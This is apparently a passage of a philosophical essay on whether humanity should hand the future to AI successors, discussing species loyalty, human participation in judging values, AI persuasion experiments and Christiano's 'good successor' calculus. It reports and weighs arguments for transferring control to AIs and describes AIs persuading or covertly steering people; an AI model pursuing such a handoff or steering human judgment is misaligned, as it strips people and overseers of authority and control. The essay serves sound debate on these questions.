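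Killing the family is a misleading test of loyalty to it, because it would be just as wrong to kill a stranger's family and replace it with a better one. A preference for one's own family matters more in cases like Derek Shiller's, where humans have fewer children and give way to happier beings without violence. In such a case, Panickssery could say that she wants great-grandchildren. A reader replied that people are also born with an urge to hurt those who oppose them, and that an inborn preference still needs our endorsement. That is true, but most people who think hard about their love for their families do endorse it. It is harder to extend the preference from a family of perhaps twenty people to eight billion, nearly all of them strangers.

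*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends an attitude that could support that step. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, thought that we should have a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. Cherishing a thing means, in part, having a reason to regret losing that particular thing, even if something at least as good takes its place. People who care only about the amount of value have no such reason. People can also value something because of their special relation to it, as they value the house they grew up in. Cohen also thought that we should simply accept some things as given. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes the essay, notes that the bias is not absolute and that a sufficiently great gain could outweigh it.

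This challenges the first premise of the transfer argument, that only the amount of value matters. It also blocks the regress in Shiller's argument, in which every successor must in turn give way to a better one. Cohen's bias favours whoever already exists, so it would favour keeping humanity now, but if AIs replaced us anyway, it would then favour keeping them over any better successor.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that defenders of maximizing value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting history as a source of value. A perfect new cathedral lacks an old one's eight centuries of history, so it may not be more valuable. This reply would weaken the successionist case, because a civilization of outsiders would start with a deficit, while heirs would at least have a share in human history. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about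 the Valuable*, suggests that the bias is best explained by how an act affects the valuable objects themselves. On such a view, destroying the old cathedral is a loss to that cathedral, and building a new one cannot make up for it.

Samuel Scheffler, whose account of valuing Callard adopts, believed that valuing something involves wanting it to last. He asked how people would feel if they learned that humanity had become infertile. Everyone alive would live out a normal life, but no generation would follow. Scheffler expected many activities to lose much of their point, including cancer research and probably a good deal of art and scholarship. So what we value now depends, more than we usually notice, on strangers who haven't been born.

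If Scheffler is right, the loss that Shiller treats as small would fall on living people long before the last human died. But Scheffler's example doesn't show that the later valuers must be human. A historian might be content to leave an unfinished book to an AI that cared about the subject, as John Danaher's proposal for artificial offspring suggests. But a cancer researcher is working for people who can get cancer. If our successors had no interest in either project, both would be nearly as pointless as if nobody came after us.

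### Loyalty to the species

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2008) argues that "it's a human being" can be a good reason without further support. People who hear that others are trapped in a burning building send help before asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Critics say that this treats humans as the most important beings there are. Williams replies that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important, and that the preference requires only that humans be more important *to us*, which they are.

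Many philosophers would replace the preference for our own species with a list of qualities that earn a being special concern, such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams asks why these qualities should count if membership of our species doesn't. If they count because we care about them, we care about human beings too. If they count because a world that contains them is simply better, the argument again relies on cosmic importance. One could ask Daniel Faggella the same question about consciousness and *potentia*.

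This doesn't refute the critics, though. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that someone can judge from an ordinary human point of view that humans are *not* more important. Without a cosmic standpoint to support either side, the dispute is between two attitudes that humans can hold.

Williams ends by imagining benevolent, reasonable visitors from space who have more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture is destabilizing, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans collaborate and others resist. Collaborators who rely on universal principles may even have to accept our removal, if the visitors discover that things here will never improve until we are gone. Williams says the only question left at that point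 is "Which side are you on?"

The alien visitors closely resemble the reflective AIs to which Bentham's Bulldog would hand decisions. On Conversations with Tyler (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen told the philosopher Peter Singer that he knew of no utilitarian who would fight for the aliens, and Singer replied that he himself would. Singer was assuming that the aliens were wise and gave full weight to human interests. Cowen then supposed only that they were happier than us and would do better with the Earth. Singer still sided with them, on the grounds that he owed his species no loyalty above the general good.

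In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1989) begins his argument against species preference with other prejudices, citing the movements for the liberation of black people and women. As *Science and Speciesism* notes, he popularized the word *speciesism*, which Shiller uses to dismiss people's regret at the end of humanity. Singer's argument can be outlined in three steps.

1. It is a prejudice to give someone's interests less weight because of race or sex.
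2. Species, like race and sex, makes no difference in itself to how much an interest matters.
3. So it is a prejudice to give someone's interests less weight because of species.

According to a Business Insider story quoted in Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human.

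Williams responds to the general charge that favouring humans is like racism or sexism. He says that racists and sexists, once they had to justify themselves, invented false claims about their victims' abilities. People who favour humans don't usually offer any such claims, so their preference works differently, though he admits that it could still be a prejudice. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* also argues that people can be speciesists without being prejudiced. Opponents of succession have a simpler reply, because they can accept Singer's conclusion about interests. A woman who leaves her house to her son needn't think that the neighbours' children feel less pain. Similarly, someone could give an AI's suffering full weight and still not want to leave the world to it. Singer would presumably answer that leaving the world to someone is different from leaving them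 a house, and that with so much at stake we should choose whatever does the most good.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary because it is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. If half of humanity turned out to be made of silicon, he argues, we would hardly care. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by saying that the relevant idea of a human being is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics. We would still call our silicon neighbours human. This answers the charge that the loyalty is about chromosomes, but it also makes the boundary less secure. If people made of silicon could be human because they had always lived among us, AIs that had lived among us for long enough might come to count as human too.

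### If AIs favour their own kind

If humans may favour other humans simply for being human, AIs may presumably favour other AIs. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams recalls a similar argument by Robert Nozick, that if our greater intelligence entitles us to eat animals, much cleverer alien visitors could claim a right to eat us. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights in that situation. He quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who held that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and so was he in striking it down.

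Someone who accepts Stirner's view can consistently favour humans but cannot complain if AIs favour AIs, which is a poor position for humans if they may soon be the weaker side. Williams also concedes that his defence assumes a world in which no other creature can argue with us. He says the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, but if we had visitors who could reason and follow rules, we would also have to ask how to live together. The same would be true of AIs with those abilities.

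Most people accept partiality within limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter instead of on needier children, but he may not steal another child's kidney for her. If the same holds between kinds, AIs could reasonably prefer a future with more AIs, and people one with more people, but neither may kill or sterilize the other to get it. This answers the objection about rights, but powerful AIs that favour their own kind could still outspend or outvote us without attacking anyone.

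AIs also might not see all other AIs as their own kind. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but never try, because they don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. AIs trained by different companies for different purposes may be no more united. People who hope AIs will stay divided have a reason to be careful about telling them that everyone should be loyal to their own kind.

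### Alexander's conditions

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. In a hopeful one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, and make beautiful art, even if we couldn't understand it. In a bad one, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall between these. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious and were many distinct individuals instead of a single hive mind. He also hopes they would care about art, philosophy and science for more than their usefulness, though he notes that music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

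He is sceptical of the hope that humans will simply merge with AIs. For about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects other fields to go through a similar period, which will end before merging becomes possible.

Even if successors met all of these conditions, Alexander would hesitate. He imagines scientists discovering that an alien fleet is coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources, and that we have a way to stop it. The aliens are more advanced than we are and just as conscious. In this case, he thinks even Page would side with humanity, and that this would be no more bigoted than Native Americans not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is superior. He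 would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

The alien fleet example shows that people may defend themselves against a superior attacker, but this right doesn't depend on any special loyalty to humans. A robot colony could invoke the same right against a human fleet. Alexander's conditions don't settle the case in which outsiders never attack, and humans dwindle or lose influence without anyone violating their rights. Resisting Williams's peaceful visitors is much harder to justify on Alexander's grounds than resisting Alexander's invaders.

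### What each argument protects

Two futures help separate the arguments. In the first, people freely have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left, and AI heirs carry on the debates and projects that people cared about. In the second, outsiders take control and keep every living person and their descendants safe and comfortable.

| Argument | AI heirs and no humans | Outsiders in control, humans safe | What it supports |
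|---|---|---|---|
| Each generation should approve the next | No objection if upbringing counts as descent | Objects | Continuity of values |
| Our projects need later valuers | Objects only where a project needs humans | Objects if people's projects lose their point | Continuity of values |
| Attachment to one's family | Objects | Mostly satisfied | Survival of persons and their descendants |
| Bias towards existing valuable things | Objects to the end of humanity | Objects if it ends valued ways of life | Both, unless the gain is great enough |
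| Loyalty to the human species | Objects | Objects to rule that reshapes human life | Survival of humans and their ways of life |
| Rights against force | No objection | Objects only if they take control by force | Protection of persons from attack |
| People need time to follow a change | Objects only if it is too fast | Objects only if it is too fast | A slower pace |

Continuity of values and human survival could conflict. Some of Panickssery's readers thought that humanity, after long reflection, might freely embrace succession and even come to think it cruel to have a child without enhancements. If people reached that view through their own valuing and then handed the world to their heirs, the continuity argument would give no reason to stop them. Anyone who still wanted to stop them would be relying on loyalty to human beings, and would need to defend that loyalty directly.

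## Whether humans must keep taking part in judging what is good

People could survive, keep their rights and live very well while leaving all further thinking about right and wrong to AIs. Whether that would be a loss depends on what people contribute when they judge how to live.

Humans might contribute to judging what is good in three ways. They provide *evidence*, because they know what human lives are like. They have *authority* if decisions about them need their consent. Their participation may also be *part of the good itself*, if values worked out without them would not be theirs.

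People can contribute to judging what is good by giving evidence from their experience, exercising authority over their own lives, and working out their own customs. Talk of keeping humans "in the loop" tends to conflate these roles, although an AI could replace people in some of them much more easily than in others. Suppose an island of 3,000 people asks a very capable AI how to care for the dying and mourn the dead. A widow who nursed her husband for a year can give evidence of what those months were like. A dying man has authority over his own care, so nobody may move him to the hospital against his will, even if he would be more comfortable there. And the islanders may care about their way of mourning partly because they and their grandparents worked it out.

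### What people know about their own lives

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI that far surpasses us intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. It would resemble the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows everything about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and so doesn't know what it is like to see red. Such an AI would need people to tell it what human experience is like. Conitzer allows that people might be able to tell it enough at the start, but it could then do without further accounts only if human lives stayed much the same. For example, a widow's account of her grief today might not help the AI much in understanding grief among people who live to 300.

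An AI could also study people's bodies and brains. Lang (2025) points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that philosophers of mind dispute whether a person could add anything to complete measurements. Until this is settled, Lang would treat people's reports about themselves as evidence that the measurements don't already contain. This seems sensible, though people are unreliable witnesses. For example, an islander who has just seen the bill for his father's big funeral may sincerely insist that he never wanted one, even if he did.

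A capable AI could take over much of the work of judging what is good, and perhaps all of it. Even if it still needed people to report on their own experience, that role would give them very little power. A doctor asks a patient where it hurts and then makes the diagnosis. An AI ruler could likewise interview everyone it governed once a week and then do whatever it thought best, so the need for human evidence doesn't prevent control from passing to AI.

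### Whose consent is needed

Greater ability doesn't confer authority. An AI that could predict perfectly that the dying man would agree to go to hospital would still have to ask him. His wife may know exactly what he will answer, but she can't sign for him unless he has given her that power. People can give an AI such a power too, and can normally take it back. But Lang thinks there is a limit to what they can give. Submitting to a dictatorial AI advisor would defeat the purpose of having a personal advisor, much as John Stuart Mill thought that selling oneself into slavery defeats the purpose of liberty. Lang thinks this is true even for someone who believes that there are moral truths and that the AI knows them better.

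People could keep this authority without directing what AIs do. But control, as Chin and colleagues describe it, takes more than a legal right. People have to notice what is happening, decide what to do about it and intervene in time. If the islanders received a 4,000-page plan every morning and had until noon to object, they could hardly ever use their veto.

Bentham's Bulldog, who would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values, doubts that people need authority over common affairs. On a number of plausible views, he says, the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them. We already let elected representatives decide most things, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop.

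But voters can remove their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. In the cancer case, experts choose which drugs to develop, but each patient decides whether to take one. The example therefore supports leaving research to experts, but not treating patients against their will. Bentham's Bulldog also says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through some legal process, like a constitutional convention. He wants this as insurance against mistakes, but it would preserve much of the authority he argues people can do without.

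His argument from numbers is harder to answer. If digital minds vastly outnumber humans, and AIs are more likely than humans to take those minds' interests seriously, a handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. He thinks this would clearly be worth it, just as it would be worth taking away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

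Those billions of beings would have a claim to be heard, which is a reason to give them votes but not to take votes from humans. Keeping their votes might make little practical difference to humans, since they would lose every ballot on which the two groups disagreed. But each person would still have authority over their own life, including a dying man's right to stay at home, however large the electorate grew.

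### Values that people work out together

Some philosophers think people should do more than consent, because they believe a society's members make its norms. They imagine ten million alien refugees crash-landing on Earth, unable to leave. The aliens and humans are similar enough to live together but differ in their needs, abilities and values. A correct moral theory might not settle everything about how to share the planet, so they would have to negotiate laws, customs and even an idea of a good life that leaves room for both. On this view, the arrival of AI puts us in a similar position.

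1. People partly make the norms and ideals they live by, and do not only discover them.
2. Deliberating together is what makes those norms and ideals people's own.
3. If outsiders imposed values on people, those values would not be their own, even if people would have reached the same ones by themselves.
4. So outsiders should not impose a whole set of values on humanity, even the right one.

The first premise is easiest to accept if there are no moral truths. But the argument can still hold if moral realism is true, because moral truths might leave many questions open, and people would still have to come to hold the true values as their own. The third premise is an unusually pure form of the constitutive claim, because the imposed values and the ones people developed themselves are identical. Any difference between them must come from how people got them.

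Suppose the AI works out exactly the funeral rites that the islanders would have reached after thirty years of debate. If it forced the rites on them, they would feel that strangers had taken over their mourning. Defenders of the argument rightly object to this suffering and alienation. But if the AI instead described the rites so attractively that everyone was happy to use them within days, nobody would feel alienated, and the objection would need another basis.

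The islanders might not understand their own rites. If they didn't know why there was a night without lamps, they couldn't tell whether to keep it when circumstances changed. The AI could explain, and they could question the explanation and perhaps change the rite, but then they would be taking part. They would also have missed thirty years of arguing about their dead, in which some families would have reconciled and others would have stopped speaking. No AI could go through those years for them, though some of the islanders might not want to go through them either.

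It is also unclear who "we" are. Hardly anyone helped to write the constitution they live under. If fifty scholars wrote the island's funeral rites, the other 2,950 people would have had no more part in writing them than if the AI had done it. A defender can say that ordinary people take part by using the rites, adapting them, complaining about them and teaching them to their children. That is plausible, but over a generation the islanders could do all of this with an AI's rites too, as Germans did with democracy after 1945. The third premise is therefore much more convincing when values are first introduced than fifty years later, provided people can still change them.

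The argument also allows some deference. People who deliberate together often decide to trust experts, and they could decide to trust AIs on certain matters. Defenders don't count that as imposition, since people agreed to it.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that good decisions matter more than who makes them. He assumes that we can tell how good a decision is without considering who made it. But if taking part in decisions is part of a good life, a decision made without people is worse in at least that respect. The dispute is then about how much worse, since he can accept that participation has some value and still say that galaxies full of happy beings outweigh it.

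A defender could resist this by treating participation as a factor that multiplies everything else, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, where one very low score makes the total very low. But this would imply that a world of loving, curious people who had left moral philosophy to machines was nearly worthless, which is hard to believe, even if that world might be missing something. And if people were torturing digital minds, the victims couldn't wait for humans to finish deliberating, just as enslaved people couldn't. Participation seems to matter most for the values that guide people's own lives.

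Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if it is bad to leave humans out, AIs that are better at moral reasoning than we are would presumably know this and leave people room to decide. They might, but people would then be taking part with the AIs' permission, and if the AIs wrongly concluded that human participation was worthless, nobody else would have the power to correct them.

### Answers without understanding

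Mathematicians have already had to ask what they want from answers that machines can find. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Three days after the announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), in which they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

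According to the signatories, solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, ideally until any student could learn them from a textbook. Professors also set problems to develop their students' skills, regardless of the answers' value. The signatories say that if nobody takes up the ideas that AIs produce, the chain by which mathematicians pass on understanding will break. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared the difference to that between climbing Everest and being airdropped on its summit.

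Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives a good illustration of their point. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove the simplest case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those.

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
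| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of the differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Next differences | 6, 6 |

The numbers settle at 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that fourth powers settle in the same way at 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that higher powers continue the pattern. None of this proved Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. If an AI had given him the proof, he probably would have missed this discovery.

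But Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, didn't sign the declaration. He thinks some mathematicians want understanding above all, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He counts himself among the many whose temperament the declaration seems to treat as wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) adds replies from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and M. Levent Doğan. Nguyen notes that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Doğan agrees with the signatories that understanding is the aim, but notes that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they produce. He also asks why anyone should assume that AIs will become superb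 at proving theorems without coming to understand them.

Doğan's question matters for succession. If AIs did understand the theorems, someone who accepted the transfer argument could say that nothing had been lost, because the understanding would exist and it wouldn't matter who had it. A mathematician could answer that she wanted to understand the theorems herself. Her wish is no more selfish or confused than a climber's wish to climb a mountain herself, which another climber's success wouldn't satisfy.

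The comparison between mathematics and ethics holds only in part. A theorem is true even if nobody understands it, and a computer can check the proof. If there are no moral truths, a way of mourning can't be checked like that, and the only test may be whether the islanders would accept it once they understood it. In that case, participation matters more in ethics than in mathematics. But an unsolved conjecture hurts nobody, so the medalists' argument applies poorly to questions about whom we should stop hurting.

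### What it would cost to satisfy limited judges

Requiring human participation could also mean missing out on much that is good, because we may lack the concepts to judge what a much better mind could do. Conitzer imagines that ants have gained the power to direct humans, who do what the ants want as the ants understand it. Seven short fictional memoirs by humans living under different versions of this arrangement show how each one goes wrong.

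| What the humans do for the ants | How it turns out |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | The humans never develop science, and a disease destroys colonies |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| The usual tasks, with freedom to study in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus, but many colonies collapse |
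| Nothing except provide information | They can't explain infection to ants, so the ants die |
| Only things that ants would recognize, though for reasons of their own | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the anthill and other sacred things unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who never leave Earth |
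| Whatever a council decides the ants would want if they understood | They send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light, amid controversy |

Conitzer finds none of these fully satisfactory. If humans may only inform the ants, or act in ways that ants recognize, the ants have a very strong form of authority, but they die of something humans could have treated. Under the council, the ants provide only evidence. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand relativity would have to be very different from real ants. If the council simply maximized the ants' pleasure, it would mostly be following its own idea of what is good for them.

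People, unlike ants, can consent to things they don't fully understand. A patient who doesn't know how an anaesthetic works can still ask what will happen to her, what the risks are and how other patients got on, and then agree or refuse. Such consent depends on language and a record of past results, so it would work better for treating a disease than for rearranging a galaxy.

Keeping humans involved in judging what is good would work better if AIs were only somewhat cleverer than we are. Conitzer considers this possibility, in which people could still usefully weigh in with a lot of effort and help, but sees no reason to be confident of it. After a century of quantum physics, we still have little intuitive grasp of the theory. Yet people who don't understand it can decide sensibly whether to have an MRI scan, which depends on quantum effects. Similarly, people don't need to understand everything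 an AI knows to judge what it proposes to do to them, although some proposals may be beyond them.

Conitzer adds that people who believe in moral truths may be more comfortable leaving things to a superintelligence, because there would be something for it to get right. But he asks whether they would still be willing to do so if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

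### Whether AIs could steer the judges

If AIs could get people to approve of anything, human approval would mean very little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on AI persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

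The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AIs moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans. AIs also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

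The AIs' advantage seems to come mostly from volume and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while AIs wrote almost 300 words and answered at once. When the researchers made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. The AIs in these experiments had instructions to persuade by providing information, which seems to fit this definition of persuasion. But a reader can weigh one or two claims in a short message much more easily than page after page of claims that arrive instantly, so people may be given more reasons than they can inspect. Slowing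 AIs down would help, but it would also slow down their honest explanations.

Covert influence looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

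Kalla and colleagues conclude that studies which assign people to talk with a persuasive chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside such studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use it.

This is reassuring about elections but less so about a handoff. People who had come to rely on AIs for moral guidance would start the open conversations themselves, by asking what they ought to think, so the 21-point shift is a better guide to their case than the 1-point covert shift. Even the covert effect might matter if it kept adding up, since a point every eight weeks is more than six points a year, but the experiment was too short to show whether it would. The size of a shift also doesn't show whether people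 were misled or moved towards a better view.

### Advice that leaves a judgment one's own

A ban on persuasive AIs would also deprive people of good arguments, so it would be more useful to learn what kind of advice lets people keep judging for themselves. Lang discusses personal AI advisors that help people live by their own values. Such an advisor keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and tries to bring the two closer.

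Suppose she is a lapsed vegetarian whose host has cooked her a meat dish. She asks the advisor what to do, it reminds her that she hoped to give up meat, and she replies that she no longer cares about that. The advisor may have misunderstood her all along, she may really have changed her mind, or she may be hungry and making excuses. If it always holds her to her old values, it will obstruct real changes of mind, but if it accepts whatever she says, it will indulge every passing temptation. Lang calls this dilemma the *Anchoring Problem*.

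Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which the advisor and the user have to give each other reasons, and the advisor neither flatters her nor replaces her judgment. The advisor can ask when and why she changed her mind, and it should expect a better explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one. It may decline to revise its picture of her until she gives one, but it may not coerce her or veto her choice of what to eat. Lang thinks this matters especially where neither option is better than the other, because then there is no answer for an AI to discover and she has to decide.

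A person's judgment remains her own if she can examine the reasons for the advice she receives and reject it. Ammann's similar test for legitimate value change is whether people can slow, stop or redirect it. But Lang recognizes that many people trust machines too readily. If an AI advisor wrongly tells a woman that she has always cared most about her career, she may believe it and start to live that way. Lang would therefore make advisors cautious with users who haven't expressed a preference. He considers the danger of such influence old, since advertisers, friends and family already shape our values, but the comparison is less reassuring now that AIs can out-argue champion debaters. If both sides have to justify themselves, the better arguer has an advantage even when it is wrong. A person would need time away from the conversation, and preferably someone else to talk to.

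Private advisors could also undermine collective deliberation. Each of the 3,000 islanders might reach a thoughtful view about mourning with an advisor's help without ever discussing it with a neighbour. Lang expects many advisors to encourage their users to learn from other people. Encouragement wouldn't be enough for a shared custom, because no islander can decide alone what everyone will do at a funeral.

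### Wiser people, more time and what developers promise

Joe Carlsmith's idea is that the successor should be a wiser civilization, in which people would keep all of these roles. As Faggella summarizes their interview, Carlsmith sees AI as a set of tools that might make us clearer thinkers and better philosophers, not as a replacement for humanity. The people judging the future would then be better at it than we are.

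Bentham's Bulldog thinks such partnerships are valuable but temporary, like those between human players and chess programs. He also thinks AI advisors would have talked past societies out of some terrible mistakes, but probably not all of them. That seems right, though AIs that learned their values from those societies' writings might have shared some of the mistakes, and handing them the future would then have given those mistakes more power.

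The chess comparison works only if people take part solely to improve the result. Millions of people still play chess, and none of them would be better off if a program played their games for them. If taking part is valuable in itself, people have a reason to keep judging even when they don't improve the answer. That reason is weaker when a bad answer would hurt someone else. Also, the word "tools" fits only AIs that don't care about anything. If some AIs came to care about things, a wise civilization would have to listen to them as well as use them.

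Better judges may also need more time. In the *long reflection*, an idea associated with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then put off irreversible choices while it worked out what is worth doing. AIs might finish their part of this work in an afternoon and report their conclusions to everyone. But as Torges argues, being told what you would come to value doesn't make you value it. If people are to reach the conclusions for themselves, the reflection has to move at a pace they can follow.

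Most people would probably not spend those years on moral philosophy. If the islanders held a meeting about funeral rites, perhaps forty of them would come. The meeting would still have some value for the rest, who could have come and may turn up next year after a death in the family. Each person probably needs a standing chance to take part rather than a duty to do so, which would burden many of them.

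Developers have made clearer promises to protect human authority than to protect human participation. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. People could keep this kind of control and still approve the AIs' recommendations without thinking about them.

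OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to addressing the issue. The version OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, includes human agency among its five values and makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of what people value. The oversight preserves some of people's authority, but how much the Spec protects their part in forming values depends on what OpenAI counts as human agency.

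Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes, also includes human judgment in its account of ethics. When Claude has to fall back on the guidance's own ideals, it should follow them as refined in ways that people committed to those ideals "would readily endorse". An AI could try to work out what people would endorse without asking anyone, much as the council did for the ants. Dario Amodei's defence of self-determination seems to require more, because people aren't governing themselves just because an AI can predict what they would endorse.

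## Waiting, dividing the future, and successors as insurance

A promise to keep humans in control leaves open what they should do with that control, so people could support it whether they hope that AIs will one day replace us or hope that they never will. Those who hope for replacement could support it because it would give people time to choose the right AIs. Several proposals are meant to give people a course they can take while they still disagree about succession.

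### Christiano's good successor

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether it could be worth handing the world to an *unaligned* AI, meaning one that does not try to do what humans want. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. An aligned AI easily qualifies, because people who gave it control would still get what they wanted. It is harder to determine which unaligned AIs qualify.

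Christiano warns against letting sympathy for AIs decide whether we hand them the future. An AI may be able to suffer, which would be a reason to treat it well, but it might still want nothing of value. Some people picture AIs as our children, but he thinks it is just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe doing something like maximizing profit. The automated PepsiCo might seem more human than we do, because companies will be able to design AIs that win our sympathy.

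He still thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He gives an example that he admits is wildly impractical, in which the builders simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. Then they show its members the real world and give them control of it. These people would be outsiders, but their values would have developed much as ours did.

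The case for trusting simulated civilizations is a version of the golden rule. If many civilizations in the universe face the same dangerous step of building AI, each might prefer a world run by a simulated civilization to a 10 percent chance of extinction. Suppose there are 100 such civilizations, and half are willing to hand over their worlds. If these 50 choose their successors at random, 25 of their worlds go to willing civilizations and 25 to unwilling ones. The unwilling group also keeps about 45 of its own worlds, after losing a tenth to extinction. It then has about 70 worlds and the willing group has 25, though each would have had about 45 if nobody had handed over anything. Christiano would therefore release a simulated civilization only if tests showed that it would do the same for others, which would leave the willing group with all 50 of its worlds.

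Readers pointed out that this test has no obvious end. To learn whether the simulated people would hand their world to the right civilization, the builders would have to know how those people would test a third civilization, which would be testing a fourth. The simulation might also put creatures that can suffer through a whole planet's history of famine and predation. Another reader argued that we would trust the simulated people only because we expect evolution to have given them values like ours, in which case they are aligned in every way that matters. That seems right. On this argument, as on Yudkowsky's, it matters that the successors share our values, however they came by them.

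### What waiting is worth

Even if people knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI for its *option value*, since it would give people more time to decide whether to make a handover they couldn't reverse. He treats good successors as a plan B in case alignment proves too difficult.

A simple calculation shows how much the option to wait could be worth. Suppose a good successor is worth 100, a bad one 0, and a future in which humans keep control permanently 40, and that a candidate has a 60 percent chance of being good. Handing over now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100, or 60. If people wait for a perfect test, they hand over if the candidate passes and keep control if it fails, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40, or 76, 16 more than handing over now.

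Waiting can be dangerous, because a war or a plague might destroy everything before the test is ready. If the chance of that is *r*, waiting is worth 76 × (1 − *r*), which falls below 60 once *r* exceeds about 21 percent. People could therefore wait 23 years if the risk is 1 percent a year, or about 236 years if it is 0.1 percent. *r* should include only the danger that a handover would remove, since a successor might also face wars.

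Real tests make mistakes. If a test gives the right answer with probability *q*, for good and bad candidates alike, waiting is worth

0.6 × [100*q* + 40(1 − *q*)] + 0.4 × 40*q* = 24 + 52*q*.

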